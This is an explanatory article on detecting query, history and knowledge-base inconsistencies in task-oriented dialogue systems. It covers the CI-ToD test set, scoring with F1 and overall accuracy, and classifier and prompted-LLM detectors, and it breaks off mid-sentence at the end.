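# Detecting Inconsistent Replies in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems

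## When is an assistant's reply inconsistent?

A task-oriented dialogue system is a conversational program that helps a user complete a specific task, such as booking a table or changing a flight. The assistant's replies must agree with its knowledge base, the structured records behind the service, which are usually rows of entities with attributes such as name, area and price. They must also fit the user's current request and the dialogue history, meaning all user and assistant turns before that request. A reply that fails either requirement is inconsistent. A detector is any automated check that labels replies consistent or inconsistent.

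Engineers long built these assistants as pipelines of separate components. In *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality*, Zhang (2025) follows a restaurant search through the usual four components. A user wants modern European food at a moderate price in the south of town. The language-understanding component turns the user's words into a slot and a value, area = south. A state tracker combines this with what the user said earlier and uses it to query the database, which returns one match, Restaurant Alimentum. A policy component then chooses an action, in this case recommending the restaurant, and a generator puts the action into words: "How does restaurant Alimentum sound?" Spoken systems add speech recognition at the start and speech synthesis at the end (survey, *Dialogue Systems Engineering*, 2025). *Evaluating and Enhancing Out-of-Domain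 Generalization of Task-Oriented Dialog Systems for Task Completion* (2025) lists error propagation among the drawbacks of the pipeline design. For example, if the language-understanding component mistakes "south" for "north", the later components process the wrong request even if they make no errors themselves.

Today a single language model often does all four jobs, an arrangement known as end-to-end. Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini (2026), in *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs*, note how much this simplifies development. But it also removes a point where an engineer could check the recommendation. In the pipeline, the recommendation exists as a symbol (name = Restaurant Alimentum) before it becomes a sentence, whereas a model that writes the sentence directly may copy the name from the records or produce another that sounds right. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2021),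 in *Don't be Contradicted with Anything! CI-ToD*, give an example from DF-Net, then a leading end-to-end model. In a conversation about Whole Foods, the model gave the address of Mandarin Roots. Large language models also make such errors. Labruna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which open-source models, asked to write dialogues from a given knowledge base, were inconsistent with it at rates of up to 59%. Many current assistants fetch their records by calling an outside program, and the data it returns then takes the place of the knowledge base.

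### Query, history and knowledge base

Qin and colleagues distinguish three types of inconsistency. A reply shows query inconsistency (QI) if it does not fit the user's current request, history inconsistency (HI) if it contradicts earlier turns, and knowledge-base inconsistency (KBI) if it contradicts the knowledge base.

In their example, a navigation assistant's records show a road block near Valero, a gas station, and no traffic at Willows Market. The user asks for the address of a gas station, and the assistant gives Valero's. The user then asks for a route there that avoids heavy traffic. The assistant replies that it has found a route to Willows Market, "even though with heavy traffic".

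That one sentence earns every label. It is a QI because the user asked for Valero. It is an HI because the conversation had been about Valero and the user had not changed the subject. And it is a KBI because the record for Willows Market reads "no traffic". A detector on this scheme takes the history H, the knowledge base KB, the current request u and the reply s, and returns three separate yes-or-no answers:

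y = f([H, KB, u], s), where y = (QI, HI, KBI)

The Valero reply is coded as (1, 1, 1), and a consistent reply as (0, 0, 0). Inconsistent replies often have more than one label in CI-ToD, the test set that Qin and colleagues built on this scheme. About 65% of its replies are inconsistent, and the percentages of replies with each label add up to 122%, so an inconsistent reply has nearly two labels on average.

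The labels do not always apply together, though, as a dialogue from Labruna and colleagues shows. Its knowledge base holds three restaurants, two Spanish and one Lebanese. When the user asks for Spanish food, the assistant says there are three Spanish restaurants. This reply addresses the request but miscounts the records, so it is a KBI. The user then asks for somewhere cheap and Spanish, and the assistant offers Beirut, which "is cheap and serves Lebanese food". This agrees with the records but not with the request, so detecting the error requires reading the user's turns.

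Read literally, the definition of HI covers any reply that contradicts an earlier turn, even if the earlier turn was wrong. Suppose the assistant had gone on to correct itself and say that there were two Spanish restaurants after all. The correction would count as an HI because it contradicts an earlier turn, even though it agrees with the records.

Users also contradict themselves or change their minds. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) distinguishes an explicit revision, where the user replaces an earlier requirement, from an implicit conflict, where a new requirement fits poorly with an earlier one and the user gives no sign of revising anything. In the paper's example, a user plans a trip for a wife and children, then asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. If the assistant adds the jazz show,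 its reply fits the current request but conflicts with the history, even though the assistant has made nothing up. It would be better to ask the user what they meant. When 16 language models answered such requests freely, the best recognised the conflict in 32% of cases.

### Errors that the labels leave out

A reply can be consistent with the knowledge base and still be false. Zhang imagines a user who asks whether Café Milano is open and is told it is open until 10 PM, when its real hours are 9 AM to 8 PM. If the knowledge base lists the real hours, the reply is a KBI. But if the café shortened its hours last month and nobody updated the knowledge base, the reply matches it but is still wrong. Conversely, a reply with the correct closing time would contradict the outdated entry, and a working detector would flag it.

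Replies that omit relevant information are harder to classify. For example, an assistant could give a correct route to Valero without mentioning the road block. The reply doesn't contradict a record or an earlier turn, so neither KBI nor HI applies. QI doesn't apply if the user asked only for the address, but it arguably does if they asked to avoid traffic, because the reply leaves that request unanswered.

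Breaches of company policy are a different problem because the error can be in the assistant's actions rather than its reply. For example, an airline's assistant might refund a non-refundable ticket and then accurately tell the customer that the refund is on its way. If the assistant misdescribes the policy, however, its reply contradicts the policy's text, and a detector that has the text can compare the two.

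### Natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI) was a standard way to check whether two texts contradict each other before anyone applied it to assistants. It labels a pair of texts, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if it conflicts with the premise, or neutral if the premise does not settle it. For example, "I have a brother and 3 sisters" contradicts "I have a brother and four sisters", while owning an old car is neutral towards having pets. To check an assistant's reply, one can use a record or an earlier turn as the premise and the reply as the hypothesis.

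The examples of the sisters and the car come from *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018), which applied the method to conversation. Welleck and colleagues started with small talk in which each speaker acted out a short list of personal facts. Annotators reduced each fact to a triple such as (I, have pet, dog), and matches and conflicts between triples yielded about 310,000 labelled training pairs. One model design labelled 86% of test pairs correctly after training on this data, compared with 46% after training on pairs drawn from image captions. The researchers then used their best classifier to re-rank a chatbot's candidate replies, marking down any that seemed to contradict a personal fact. In one set of test conversations, this reduced the share in which the chatbot's first choice was a contradiction from 32.5% to 9.0%.

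Their definition of contradiction is loose. "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" count as a contradiction because the same speaker is unlikely to say both, even though a person could be both. The method also assumes that any contradiction sits within a single pair of sentences. This is mostly true for personal facts but often not for knowledge bases. For example, a false claim that there are three Spanish restaurants contradicts the count over the whole table, but no single row.

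If a reply promises a terrace and the restaurant's record has no field for terraces, the pair is neutral, and someone has to decide whether that counts as an error. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (2020), which concerns contradictions in open-ended chat, uses only the labels contradiction and non-contradiction, so the terrace promise would not be flagged. *Q²* (2021), which checks replies by generating and answering questions about them, treats neutral claims as inconsistent when it tests dialogue, on the grounds that what a speaker says should be based on the given description or the conversation so far. KBI, as defined above, requires a contradiction. The stricter rule in *Q²* seems better for a customer who books the restaurant for its terrace.

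### Two rulings on chatbots

Courts and tribunals have begun to deal with both contradicted and merely unsupported replies. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to an Air Canada page, which stated that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the reduced rate within a week. The airline refused to pay, although one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

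Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

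If the airline's page is treated as the knowledge base, the chatbot's answer was a clear knowledge base inconsistency (KBI). The answer addressed the question, and the ruling mentions no earlier turn that it contradicted. Comparing the answer with the page it linked to would have exposed the inconsistency. But the case isn't evidence about language models in particular, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked.

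A German case from 2026 concerns a medical practice, Aesthetify, whose chatbot books appointments and answers patients' questions. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the chatbot described the two doctors behind the company as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which both sides agreed was untrue. According to the judgment, published on the site of the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the practice's website had never called these two doctors specialists, though it had advertised specialist titles held by doctors it employed or used to employ. A detector that checked the reply only against the website might therefore have found the claim unsupported but not contradicted, and let it pass.

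The Higher Regional Court of Hamm granted an injunction on 12 May 2026, holding that the company would be responsible even if it had programmed the chatbot with only correct data. The ruling was not final as of June, because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the German and Canadian decisions, found no similar case yet decided in the United States.

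Some invented policies cause harm without leading to a court case. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* dates one to April 2025, when users of the coding assistant Cursor were logged out. A support bot told them that this was expected under a new login policy, but no such policy existed. Fortune described reports of users cancelling their subscriptions.

### Precision, recall and F1

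How well a detector catches such replies is a matter of counting. Suppose that people have checked 100 replies and found 20 of them inconsistent. A detector flags 25 replies, and 15 of those flags are right. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 15/25 = 0.60. Its recall, the share of errors that it flags, is 15/20 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

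The harmonic mean of precision and recall, called F1, is low when either one is low. A detector that flags all 100 replies has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.20. The ordinary average of the two is 0.60, but the F1 is 0.33.

Accuracy can make a detector look better than it is when most replies are consistent. The first detector classifies 85 of the 100 replies correctly, but a useless detector that never flags anything still gets 80 right. F1 leaves out the 70 consistent replies that the first detector correctly left unflagged, so it gives little information about how the detector handles consistent replies. Since a reply can have any combination of QI, HI and KBI, Qin and colleagues compute a separate F1 for each.

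## How was the standard test set built, and what does a score on it mean?

CI-ToD, which Qin and colleagues released in 2021, is the standard test set for detectors of QI, HI and KBI. It consists of short conversations between a driver and an in-car assistant, and the researchers inserted the errors themselves. A detector's score therefore depends partly on how they inserted the errors and how often.

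### From car conversations to planted errors

The conversations come from KVRET, a collection of 3,031 dialogues that Eric, Krishnan and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Key-Value Retrieval Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue*. Crowd workers wrote both sides. Some played a driver with a task, such as finding out the temperature in San Mateo over the next two days, and others played the car. Each worker saw the conversation so far and added one line. Those playing the car also saw a private knowledge base: a calendar, some weather forecasts or a list of nearby places. Each knowledge base had six or seven rows, which a program filled with randomly chosen values.

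Qin and colleagues first cut each dialogue after every assistant reply, so one conversation could yield several samples, each ending in a reply to judge. They dropped replies such as "You are welcome", which contain nothing for a detector to check.

A program then created the knowledge-base errors by replacing a value in the reply with a different one from the knowledge base, for example changing "gas station" to "grocery store". The other two types were harder to automate, because contradicting a request (QI) or an earlier turn (HI) requires understanding the conversation. Qin and colleagues hired Chinese undergraduates who had passed a demanding English exam. These annotators randomly assigned QI or HI to samples and rewrote each reply to match, and three more annotators checked that the new replies were fluent.

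Finally, three people labelled every sample for all three types of inconsistency. This was necessary because a planted error can create more than one type. For example, if a driver asks for a gas station and the system replies about a grocery store, the reply contains both a QI and a KBI. To qualify, annotators labelled 100 trial samples, and three experts had to judge at least 80% of their labels correct. The annotation took about 300 hours in total, which is less than two minutes per judgement even if all of that time went into the final labelling.

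Qin and colleagues give an example of a finished record in their public repository. A driver asks for the date and time of a swimming activity. The assistant replies that there are two, one on the 14th at 6 pm and one on the 12th at 7 pm. All three labels are 0. To confirm them, a detector has to find every swimming entry in the calendar, because a third one would make the reply wrong.

The finished set has 2,553 dialogues for training, 319 for validation and 318 for testing. Overall, 64.8% of the replies are inconsistent in at least one way: 52.1% have a KBI, 48.5% a QI and 21.4% an HI.

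To measure the reliability of the labels, Qin and colleagues asked two new annotators to label 1,000 of the samples again. They then calculated Fleiss' kappa, which corrects the annotators' rate of agreement for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa was 0.812, which Qin and colleagues describe as almost perfect agreement. For a label such as KBI, which applies to about half the replies, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa of 0.812 means that two annotators agree about 91% of the time. For HI, chance agreement is 66% because both annotators will usually answer "no", so the same kappa would require 94% agreement. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid kappa in *K-FinHallu*, a test set of errors in Korean financial chatbots, because it can be low when one label dominates, even if annotators nearly always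 agree. Qin and colleagues give a single kappa for all of CI-ToD, so the reliability of the HI labels alone is unknown.

### Overall accuracy

The headline score on CI-ToD is overall accuracy, the share of replies for which a detector gets all three labels right. This is a strict measure. Suppose a detector gets each label right 84% of the time. If its mistakes on the three labels are independent, it gets all three right for only 59% of replies:

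0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.59

The true overall accuracy depends on how often the mistakes fall on the same replies. If the detector always got all three labels wrong together, it would be 84%. If the detector never got more than one label wrong per reply, it would be 100% − 3 × 16% = 52%.

Overall accuracy also gives no credit for a partly correct answer. For example, the reply about Willows Market has the labels (1, 1, 1). A detector that outputs (1, 0, 1) correctly flags the reply as inconsistent, and an engineer could use that output to block it. But the detector scores zero on this reply, the same as one that outputs (0, 0, 0) and flags nothing.

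### What a guesser would score

A detector can earn a respectable F1 without reading anything. If it flags every reply, its recall is 1 and its precision is p, the share of replies that have the label. This gives:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Given the error rates across all of CI-ToD, a system that marks every reply as having all three errors would get an F1 of about 0.69 for KBI, 0.65 for QI and 0.35 for HI. Its overall accuracy would be at most 21.4%, because it gets all three labels right only when a reply has all three errors, and only 21.4% of replies have an HI.

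A detector with the opposite strategy, answering "consistent" every time, catches no errors, so each F1 is zero. But its overall accuracy is about 35%, because 35.2% of the replies contain no error.

Inconsistency rates in the test set differ slightly from those in the full set. According to the repository, 161 of the 318 test replies have a KBI, 143 have a QI and 64 have an HI. A detector that flagged every reply for all three types would therefore get F1 scores of 0.67, 0.62 and 0.34, respectively. The counts don't show how many test replies are free of errors, but if inconsistent replies have as many labels on average as in the full set, about 39% are. A detector that never flags anything would then have an overall accuracy of about 39%.

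Guessing by topic scores higher still. Navigation accounts for 43% of the test replies (138 of 318) but 69% of those with an HI (44 of 64). A detector that flags every navigation reply for HI and no others has an F1 of 0.44. The training data is skewed in the same way, with 386 of its 574 HI replies in navigation, so a trained detector could learn to guess this way.

### The 2021 scores

The table compares these guesses with the scores Qin and colleagues published in 2021. The guessers' F1 scores are calculated from the test-set counts. ESIM, InferSent and RE2 are models for comparing texts. Unlike the other five models, they had no general language training before being trained on CI-ToD.

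| Detector | QI F1 | HI F1 | KBI F1 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "consistent" | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 35–39% |
| Always "inconsistent" | 0.620 | 0.335 | 0.672 | at most 20% |
| InferSent | 0.557 | 0.031 | 0.336 | 35.6% |
| ESIM | 0.512 | 0.164 | 0.543 | 43.2% |
| RE2 | 0.655 | 0.244 | 0.739 | 48.1% |
| Longformer | 0.717 | 0.500 | 0.710 | 49.7% |
| BERT | 0.691 | 0.555 | 0.740 | 50.0% |
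| RoBERTa | 0.715 | 0.472 | 0.715 | 50.0% |
| XLNet | 0.725 | 0.487 | 0.736 | 50.9% |
| BART | 0.744 | 0.510 | 0.761 | 51.3% |
| Human experts | 0.962 | 0.805 | 0.920 | 93.2% |

InferSent's overall accuracy is about the same as that of a detector that never flags anything. ESIM is more accurate overall, but all three of its F1 scores are below those of a detector that flags everything. The five models with general language training beat both of these baselines on every measure. On HI, however, RoBERTa scores only slightly higher than a detector that flags every navigation reply.

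The order of those five models means little. BART got 163 of the 318 replies right (51.3%), XLNet got 162, and BERT got 159. The 95% margin of error on BART's score is about plus or minus 5.5 percentage points.

These scores are now out of date. *MPFToD* (2025) reports an overall accuracy of 61.0%. In *Improving Consistency Identification in Task-oriented Dialogue Through Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested prompted language models, some of which scored below 10%. A system that never flagged anything would score much higher than that.

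### How well people do

To measure human performance, Qin and colleagues asked three experts to judge the samples, and counted an answer as correct only if all three agreed. The experts' overall accuracy was 93.2%. They did worst on HI, with an F1 of 0.805.

Part of that weakness may come from the rarity of HI. If the experts missed 13 errors of a given type and raised 13 false alarms, their F1 would be 0.92 for KBI, which has 161 cases in the test set, but 0.80 for HI, which has only 64. These are close to their actual scores, so the experts may have made about as many mistakes on HI as on KBI. BART's low F1 for HI may also be partly due to this rarity. If its misses and false alarms were equally common, it made about 63 mistakes on HI and 77 on KBI.

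The definition of HI could also cause mistakes. When an assistant switches from Valero to Willows Market, an annotator has to decide whether the reply contradicts the earlier conversation or merely fails to answer the current request, and two careful annotators could disagree.

The human scores are slightly inconsistent, however. An overall accuracy of 93.2% means that at most 6.8% of replies had a wrong KBI label. But if 50.6% of replies have a KBI, as in the test set, an F1 of 0.920 implies that at least 7.5% had a wrong KBI label. That minimum applies if every mistake was a missed KBI rather than a false alarm. Qin and colleagues may have used different replies or scoring rules for the two figures. The discrepancy is small compared with the 42-point gap between the experts and BART, but it is a reason not to treat 93.2% as an exact upper limit for detectors.

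### Short conversations

The average CI-ToD sample has 3.69 utterances, including the current request and its reply, which leaves fewer than two utterances of dialogue history. If each request is followed by one reply, every sample has an even number of utterances, so at least 15% of samples must contain only one request and one reply to bring the average down to 3.69. Those samples have no history for the reply to contradict.

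Other collections have longer conversations. *Comparing Data Augmentation Methods for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2024) gives an average of 2.5 turns for KVRET and 13.68 for MultiWOZ, another set of task-oriented dialogues. But Eric and colleagues report 5.25 utterances per KVRET dialogue, so the 2.5 figure evidently counts a request and its reply as one turn. If the MultiWOZ figure counts them separately, its dialogues are about 2.6 times as long as KVRET's, rather than five times. Either way, a good HI score on CI-ToD is weak evidence that a detector would detect a contradiction with something said ten turns earlier.

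### Swaps that leave a reply true

Replacing a value doesn't always make a reply false. In an example from Eric and colleagues, a driver's calendar has three optometrist appointments, including one at 4 pm with Alex and one at 7 pm with Jeff. Suppose the assistant says, "You have an optometrist appointment at 4 pm", and the program changes the time to 7 pm. The new reply is still true, because it describes the appointment with Jeff. If the driver had asked about the appointment with Alex, the new reply would be wrong, but a detector would need the driver's request to identify the error.

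In KVRET, a swap can easily leave a reply true by coincidence, because a program filled the knowledge bases by drawing repeatedly from short lists. The weather forecasts, for example, use only 65 distinct values for all places, days, temperatures and types of weather combined. The annotators could correct the label when this happened, but Qin and colleagues don't report how often they did. If the annotators missed a case, a detector that correctly found no KBI would lose a point.

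Swapped values are also only one kind of mistake. An assistant can miscount the matching records or promise something that the records don't mention, and swapping values may produce few of these errors. A detector might even learn to recognise traces of the artificial edits instead of checking the facts.

### Errors are rarer in use

Errors are much more common in CI-ToD than they appear to be in practice. Cho and colleagues estimate that about 21.9% of replies from one deployed financial assistant contained a hallucination or a similar failure. A hallucination here is a claim that the source documents contradict or don't support. Their test set has planted errors in half of its 808 samples, a balance they describe as a stress test rather than a copy of real use.

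Rates also vary widely between systems. *AgenticFinBench* (NashNova Research, 2026) put 230 real financial questions to 18 set-ups of AI agents, and the share of responses containing a hallucinated claim ranged from 0.9% to 47.0% across set-ups. These responses are long analyses, with many more opportunities for error than a one-line reply about a gas station. Labruna and colleagues cite a higher rate, up to 59%, but it is the share of whole dialogues with at least one bad reply.

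The rate of errors affects how far an engineer can trust a flag. For example, a detector might flag 80% of inconsistent replies and wrongly flag 20% of consistent ones. If 64.8% of replies are inconsistent, as in CI-ToD, 88% of its flags would be right. That share would fall to 53% at an error rate of 21.9%, as in the deployed financial assistant, and to less than 4% at 0.9%, the lowest rate in *AgenticFinBench*.

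## How do trained classifiers and prompted language models reach a verdict?

A trained classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples to recognise inconsistent replies. A prompted language model instead gets a written definition of each error. Both have reached an overall accuracy of about 60% on CI-ToD, compared with 93% for people.

### From a table to three scores

The Valero conversation, in which the assistant offers a route to Willows Market "even though with heavy traffic", shows how a classifier works.

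In the baseline design of Qin and colleagues, a program first turns the records and the conversation into one string of text. It writes out the knowledge base row by row, as pairs of column name and cell value:

poi valero, traffic_info road_block_nearby, poi willows_market, traffic_info no_traffic

Here "poi" stands for point of interest. The researchers chose pairs over triples such as (valero, traffic_info, road_block_nearby) to save space, because they limited the input to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) for every model except Longformer. Triples repeat the place's name for every attribute, so a row with five columns takes 12 items as triples but 10 as pairs.

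The program then adds the earlier turns, the current request and the reply, in that order. Special markers show where the knowledge base begins and ends, who is speaking in each turn, and where the reply starts. Another marker, at the front, doesn't stand for any word, and the classifier uses it to gather information about the whole string.

An encoder such as BERT turns the string into vectors, or lists of numbers, one for each token. Each layer of the encoder updates every vector with a weighted average of the others, a step called attention. In this way the vector for "heavy" in the reply can pick up information from "no_traffic" in the record. After the last layer, the classifier keeps only the front marker's vector, h, and calculates its scores from that:

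y = softmax(Wh + b)

W and b are numbers that the classifier learns in training. Softmax turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If it ran across the three labels, no reply could score high on all of them, but the Valero reply should get all three labels. The formula therefore makes sense only if the classifier applies softmax to each label separately, to choose between "consistent" and "inconsistent".

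Training consists of comparing these scores with the correct labels. The measure of error is binary cross-entropy, summed over the three labels:

L = −Σ [ŷ log y + (1 − ŷ) log(1 − y)]

Here ŷ is the correct label, 0 or 1, and y is the classifier's score. Suppose the classifier gives the Valero reply 0.9 for QI, 0.4 for HI and 0.7 for KBI. All three correct labels are 1, so the loss is:

−log 0.9 − log 0.4 − log 0.7 = 0.105 + 0.916 + 0.357 = 1.378

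Two-thirds of the loss comes from HI, the only label whose predicted probability is on the wrong side of 0.5. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, so HI gets the largest correction.

The classifier has only learned from 2,553 training dialogues which combinations of words tend to go with which labels. It never looks up the row for Willows Market to compare the traffic field with the reply.

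### Learning the labels together

The three labels share one encoder, trained on their combined loss, because the same evidence often bears on more than one label. For example, a classifier that has learned to notice when a reply names a different place from the conversation can use this for both QI and HI.

Joint training helps. *CGIM* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists, for comparison, an overall accuracy of 45.0% for BART when it learned each label separately and 51.3% when it learned them together, a difference of 20 replies out of 318. F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.744 for QI and from 0.721 to 0.761 for KBI, but only from 0.496 to 0.510 for HI.

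### CGIM's cycle

With a shared encoder, the labels influence one another only indirectly. CGIM, the Cycle Guided Interactive Learning Model, adds direct connections between them. BERT processes the reply three times, once with the current request, once with the conversation and once with the knowledge base. The model then mixes the three vectors and derives a starting representation for each subtask (detecting QI, HI and KBI).

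The subtasks then exchange information through attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The formula compares Q with K to set how much weight each part of V gets. The constant d is the length of the vectors in K, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a workable range. Ordinary attention takes Q, K and V from the same representation, but CGIM's guided attention takes Q from one subtask and K and V from another. For example, if HI guides QI, the result is a summary of the HI information most relevant to QI. CGIM adds this summary to QI's own K and V, and a further attention layer combines them.

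These connections form a cycle in which HI guides QI, QI guides KBI, and KBI guides HI. A second layer lets information that has passed from HI to QI move on to KBI. Two layers worked best, with an overall accuracy of 56.3%, compared with 54.4% for one layer and 54.1% for five.

One test conversation shows why a link from HI to QI might help. A driver asks for the nearest hotel, and the assistant names the Clement Hotel. The driver then asks for the address, and the assistant gives the address of Hotel Keen. BART detected the HI but missed the QI. The driver asked for an address and got one, so the reply can be recognized as giving the wrong hotel's address only from the earlier turns. CGIM labeled both correctly.

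Qin and colleagues also removed the links one at a time. Overall accuracy fell to between 49.4% and 52.1%, roughly BART's level. When they replaced all three attention modules with plain neural layers that had the same number of parameters, accuracy was 50.7%, so the improvement doesn't come simply from making the model bigger.

CGIM's advantage over BART was largest when training data was scarce. With 5% of the training set, or about 128 dialogues, CGIM scored 38.7% and BART 27.6%. But a detector that never flags anything scores about 35–39%, so neither model had learned much of practical use. With half the data, CGIM scored 52.8%, slightly more than BART did with all of it.

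### Adapters, graphs and more training data

Later classifiers added other kinds of information. Ding, Yang and Lin (2024), in *A plug-and-play adapter for consistency identification in task-oriented dialogue systems*, used an adapter, a small module attached to an existing language model. *Improving Consistency Identification in Task-oriented Dialogue Through Multi-Agent Collaboration* describes the adapter as a way to bring the knowledge base into the model's reasoning and gives its overall accuracy as 59.2%.

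In *Examining Dialogue Consistency Based on Chapter-Level Semantic Graph*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2024) gave the classifier a graph of the conversation's meaning. The graph records who does what to whom in each sentence and includes coreference chains, which link expressions for the same thing, such as "Valero" and "the gas station". A neural network passes information along these links. Overall accuracy was 60.1% and fell to 54.4% without the coreference chains.

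The chains mattered at least as much for KBI as for HI. Removing them lowered F1 from 0.783 to 0.729 for KBI and from 0.635 to 0.587 for HI. This makes sense, because a detector can't check "it is 5 miles away" against the records unless it knows what "it" is. The graph doesn't help when speakers leave out what they are referring to. In the hotel conversation, "what is the address" contains no word for the hotel that the graph could link. Li and colleagues name such omissions as a limitation of their model.

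| Classifier | QI F1 | HI F1 | KBI F1 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, labels learned separately | 0.695 | 0.496 | 0.721 | 45.0% |
| BART, labels learned together | 0.744 | 0.510 | 0.761 | 51.3% |
| CGIM | 0.764 | 0.567 | 0.772 | 56.3% |
| Adapter (Ding and colleagues) | 0.772 | 0.624 | 0.781 | 59.2% |
| Semantic graph (Li and colleagues) | 0.791 | 0.635 | 0.783 | 60.1% |

Li and colleagues also give precision and recall for each label. Together with the number of errors of each type in the test set, these figures are enough to reconstruct the classifier's mistakes:

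| Label | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Wrong labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QI | 117 | 26 | 36 | 62 |
| HI | 40 | 24 | 22 | 46 |
| KBI | 139 | 22 | 55 | 77 |

HI has the lowest F1 but also the fewest wrong labels, because it is the rarest error. For KBI, false alarms outnumber misses by more than two to one. The classifier gets all three labels right for 60% of replies. If its mistakes on the three labels were independent, that figure would be 52%, so the mistakes tend to fall on the same replies.

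*MPFToD* (2025) tackles the shortage of training data. Conversations with a knowledge base are hard to collect, but ordinary conversations are plentiful. The framework therefore splits the detector's job into three parts and pre-trains each one separately, before any training on CI-ToD. The three tasks are matching replies with requests, judging whether a reply is consistent with the dialogue history, and masked language modelling on the knowledge base, in which the model learns to fill in hidden parts of the text.

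The result was 61.0%. The paper's abstract presents this as an increase from CGIM's 56.3%, but the semantic graph had already reached 60.1% in 2024. The gain over the semantic graph is about three replies out of 318, which is too small to show that one method is better.

### Three prompts instead of training

*Improving Consistency Identification in Task-oriented Dialogue Through Multi-Agent Collaboration* introduces MAC-CIToD, a framework that needs no labelled conversations for training, so a company can use it for a new service that has none. The framework uses a general language model with three prompts, one for each type of inconsistency. Each prompt contains an expert role for the model, a definition of the error, and an instruction to give reasons followed by a label in a fixed format. The researchers call each prompted copy of the model an agent.

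Each agent receives only part of the input. The QI agent receives the whole conversation but no records. The HI agent receives the dialogue history and the reply, and the KBI agent receives the knowledge base and the reply.

This division makes each prompt shorter but leaves out information an agent may need. For example, suppose a driver with several optometrist appointments asks about one and the assistant gives the time of another. The KBI agent will find a matching entry in the calendar but won't detect that it is the wrong one, because its prompt doesn't include the driver's question.

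In a second round, the agents answer again after receiving some of the first-round labels, but not each other's reasons or the missing text. The researchers compared three ways of sharing the labels. In the version of the central connection below, the HI agent is at the centre.

| Connection | Labels the QI agent receives | Labels the HI agent receives | Labels the KBI agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
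| Full | QI, HI, KBI | QI, HI, KBI | QI, HI, KBI |
| Cycle | KBI | QI | HI |
| Central | KBI | QI, KBI | QI |

The labels are useful because the errors often occur together. If the QI agent finds that a reply is about the wrong place, an HI is also more likely. In one case from the paper, the HI agent got its label wrong in the first round and corrected it after receiving the other labels. But how often errors coincide in CI-ToD partly reflects how the researchers planted them, so one error could be a less reliable clue to another with a real assistant.

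The best results came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. With only the first round, its overall accuracy was 48.4%. Sharing labels raised this to as much as 58.4%:

| GPT-4o, second round | QI F1 | HI F1 | KBI F1 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full connection | 0.886 | 0.550 | 0.835 | 51.2% |
| Cycle connection | 0.910 | 0.582 | 0.840 | 55.6% |
| Central connection | 0.904 | 0.629 | 0.831 | 58.4% |

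More elaborate prompting of GPT-4o did little better than the three plain prompts. Reflexion, in which the model criticises and revises its own answers, scored 50.6%. A debate between two roles, with the model also acting as referee, scored 48.4%.

The second round helped weaker models unevenly. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from 14.5% to 30.1%, still below the score of a detector that never flags anything. GPT-3.5 gained at most 1.2 percentage points. Further rounds raised its score somewhat, but each required three more calls to the model.

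The paper describes itself as the first to try large language models on this task, but Li and colleagues had already published a result for ChatGPT. ChatGPT scored 0.810 for QI, 0.625 for HI and 0.802 for KBI, with an overall accuracy of 58.0%. That accuracy nearly equals GPT-4o's best result after two rounds and is far above the 40.6% that GPT-3.5 scored with MAC-CIToD's basic prompts. ChatGPT could run on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 when Li and colleagues submitted their paper in May 2023, so the gap may come from the model, the prompt or both. Even so, simple prompting may be able to achieve more than MAC-CIToD's first-round scores suggest.

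### Higher F1, lower accuracy

In *Improving Consistency Identification in Task-oriented Dialogue Through Multi-Agent Collaboration*, GPT-4o with MAC-CIToD scores higher than the adapter of Ding and colleagues on all three F1 scores, with a large lead on QI (0.904 against 0.772). Its overall accuracy is lower, at 58.4% against 59.2%, but the difference is fewer than three replies, so the two are effectively tied on that measure. The paper's claim that GPT-4o with MAC-CIToD "comprehensively surpasses" the adapter is therefore true of the F1 scores but not of overall accuracy.

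One way a detector can have better F1 scores without better overall accuracy is for its mistakes to be spread across more replies. Suppose two detectors each give ten replies three types of label, and a reply counts as correct overall only if all three of its labels are right. Detector A gets two labels of each type wrong, all on the same two replies, so its overall accuracy is 80%. Detector B gets only one label of each type wrong, but on three different replies, so its overall accuracy is 70% even though it does better on every type of label.

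GPT-4o's mistakes were spread out in this way. F1 can be rewritten to give the number of wrong labels of each type:

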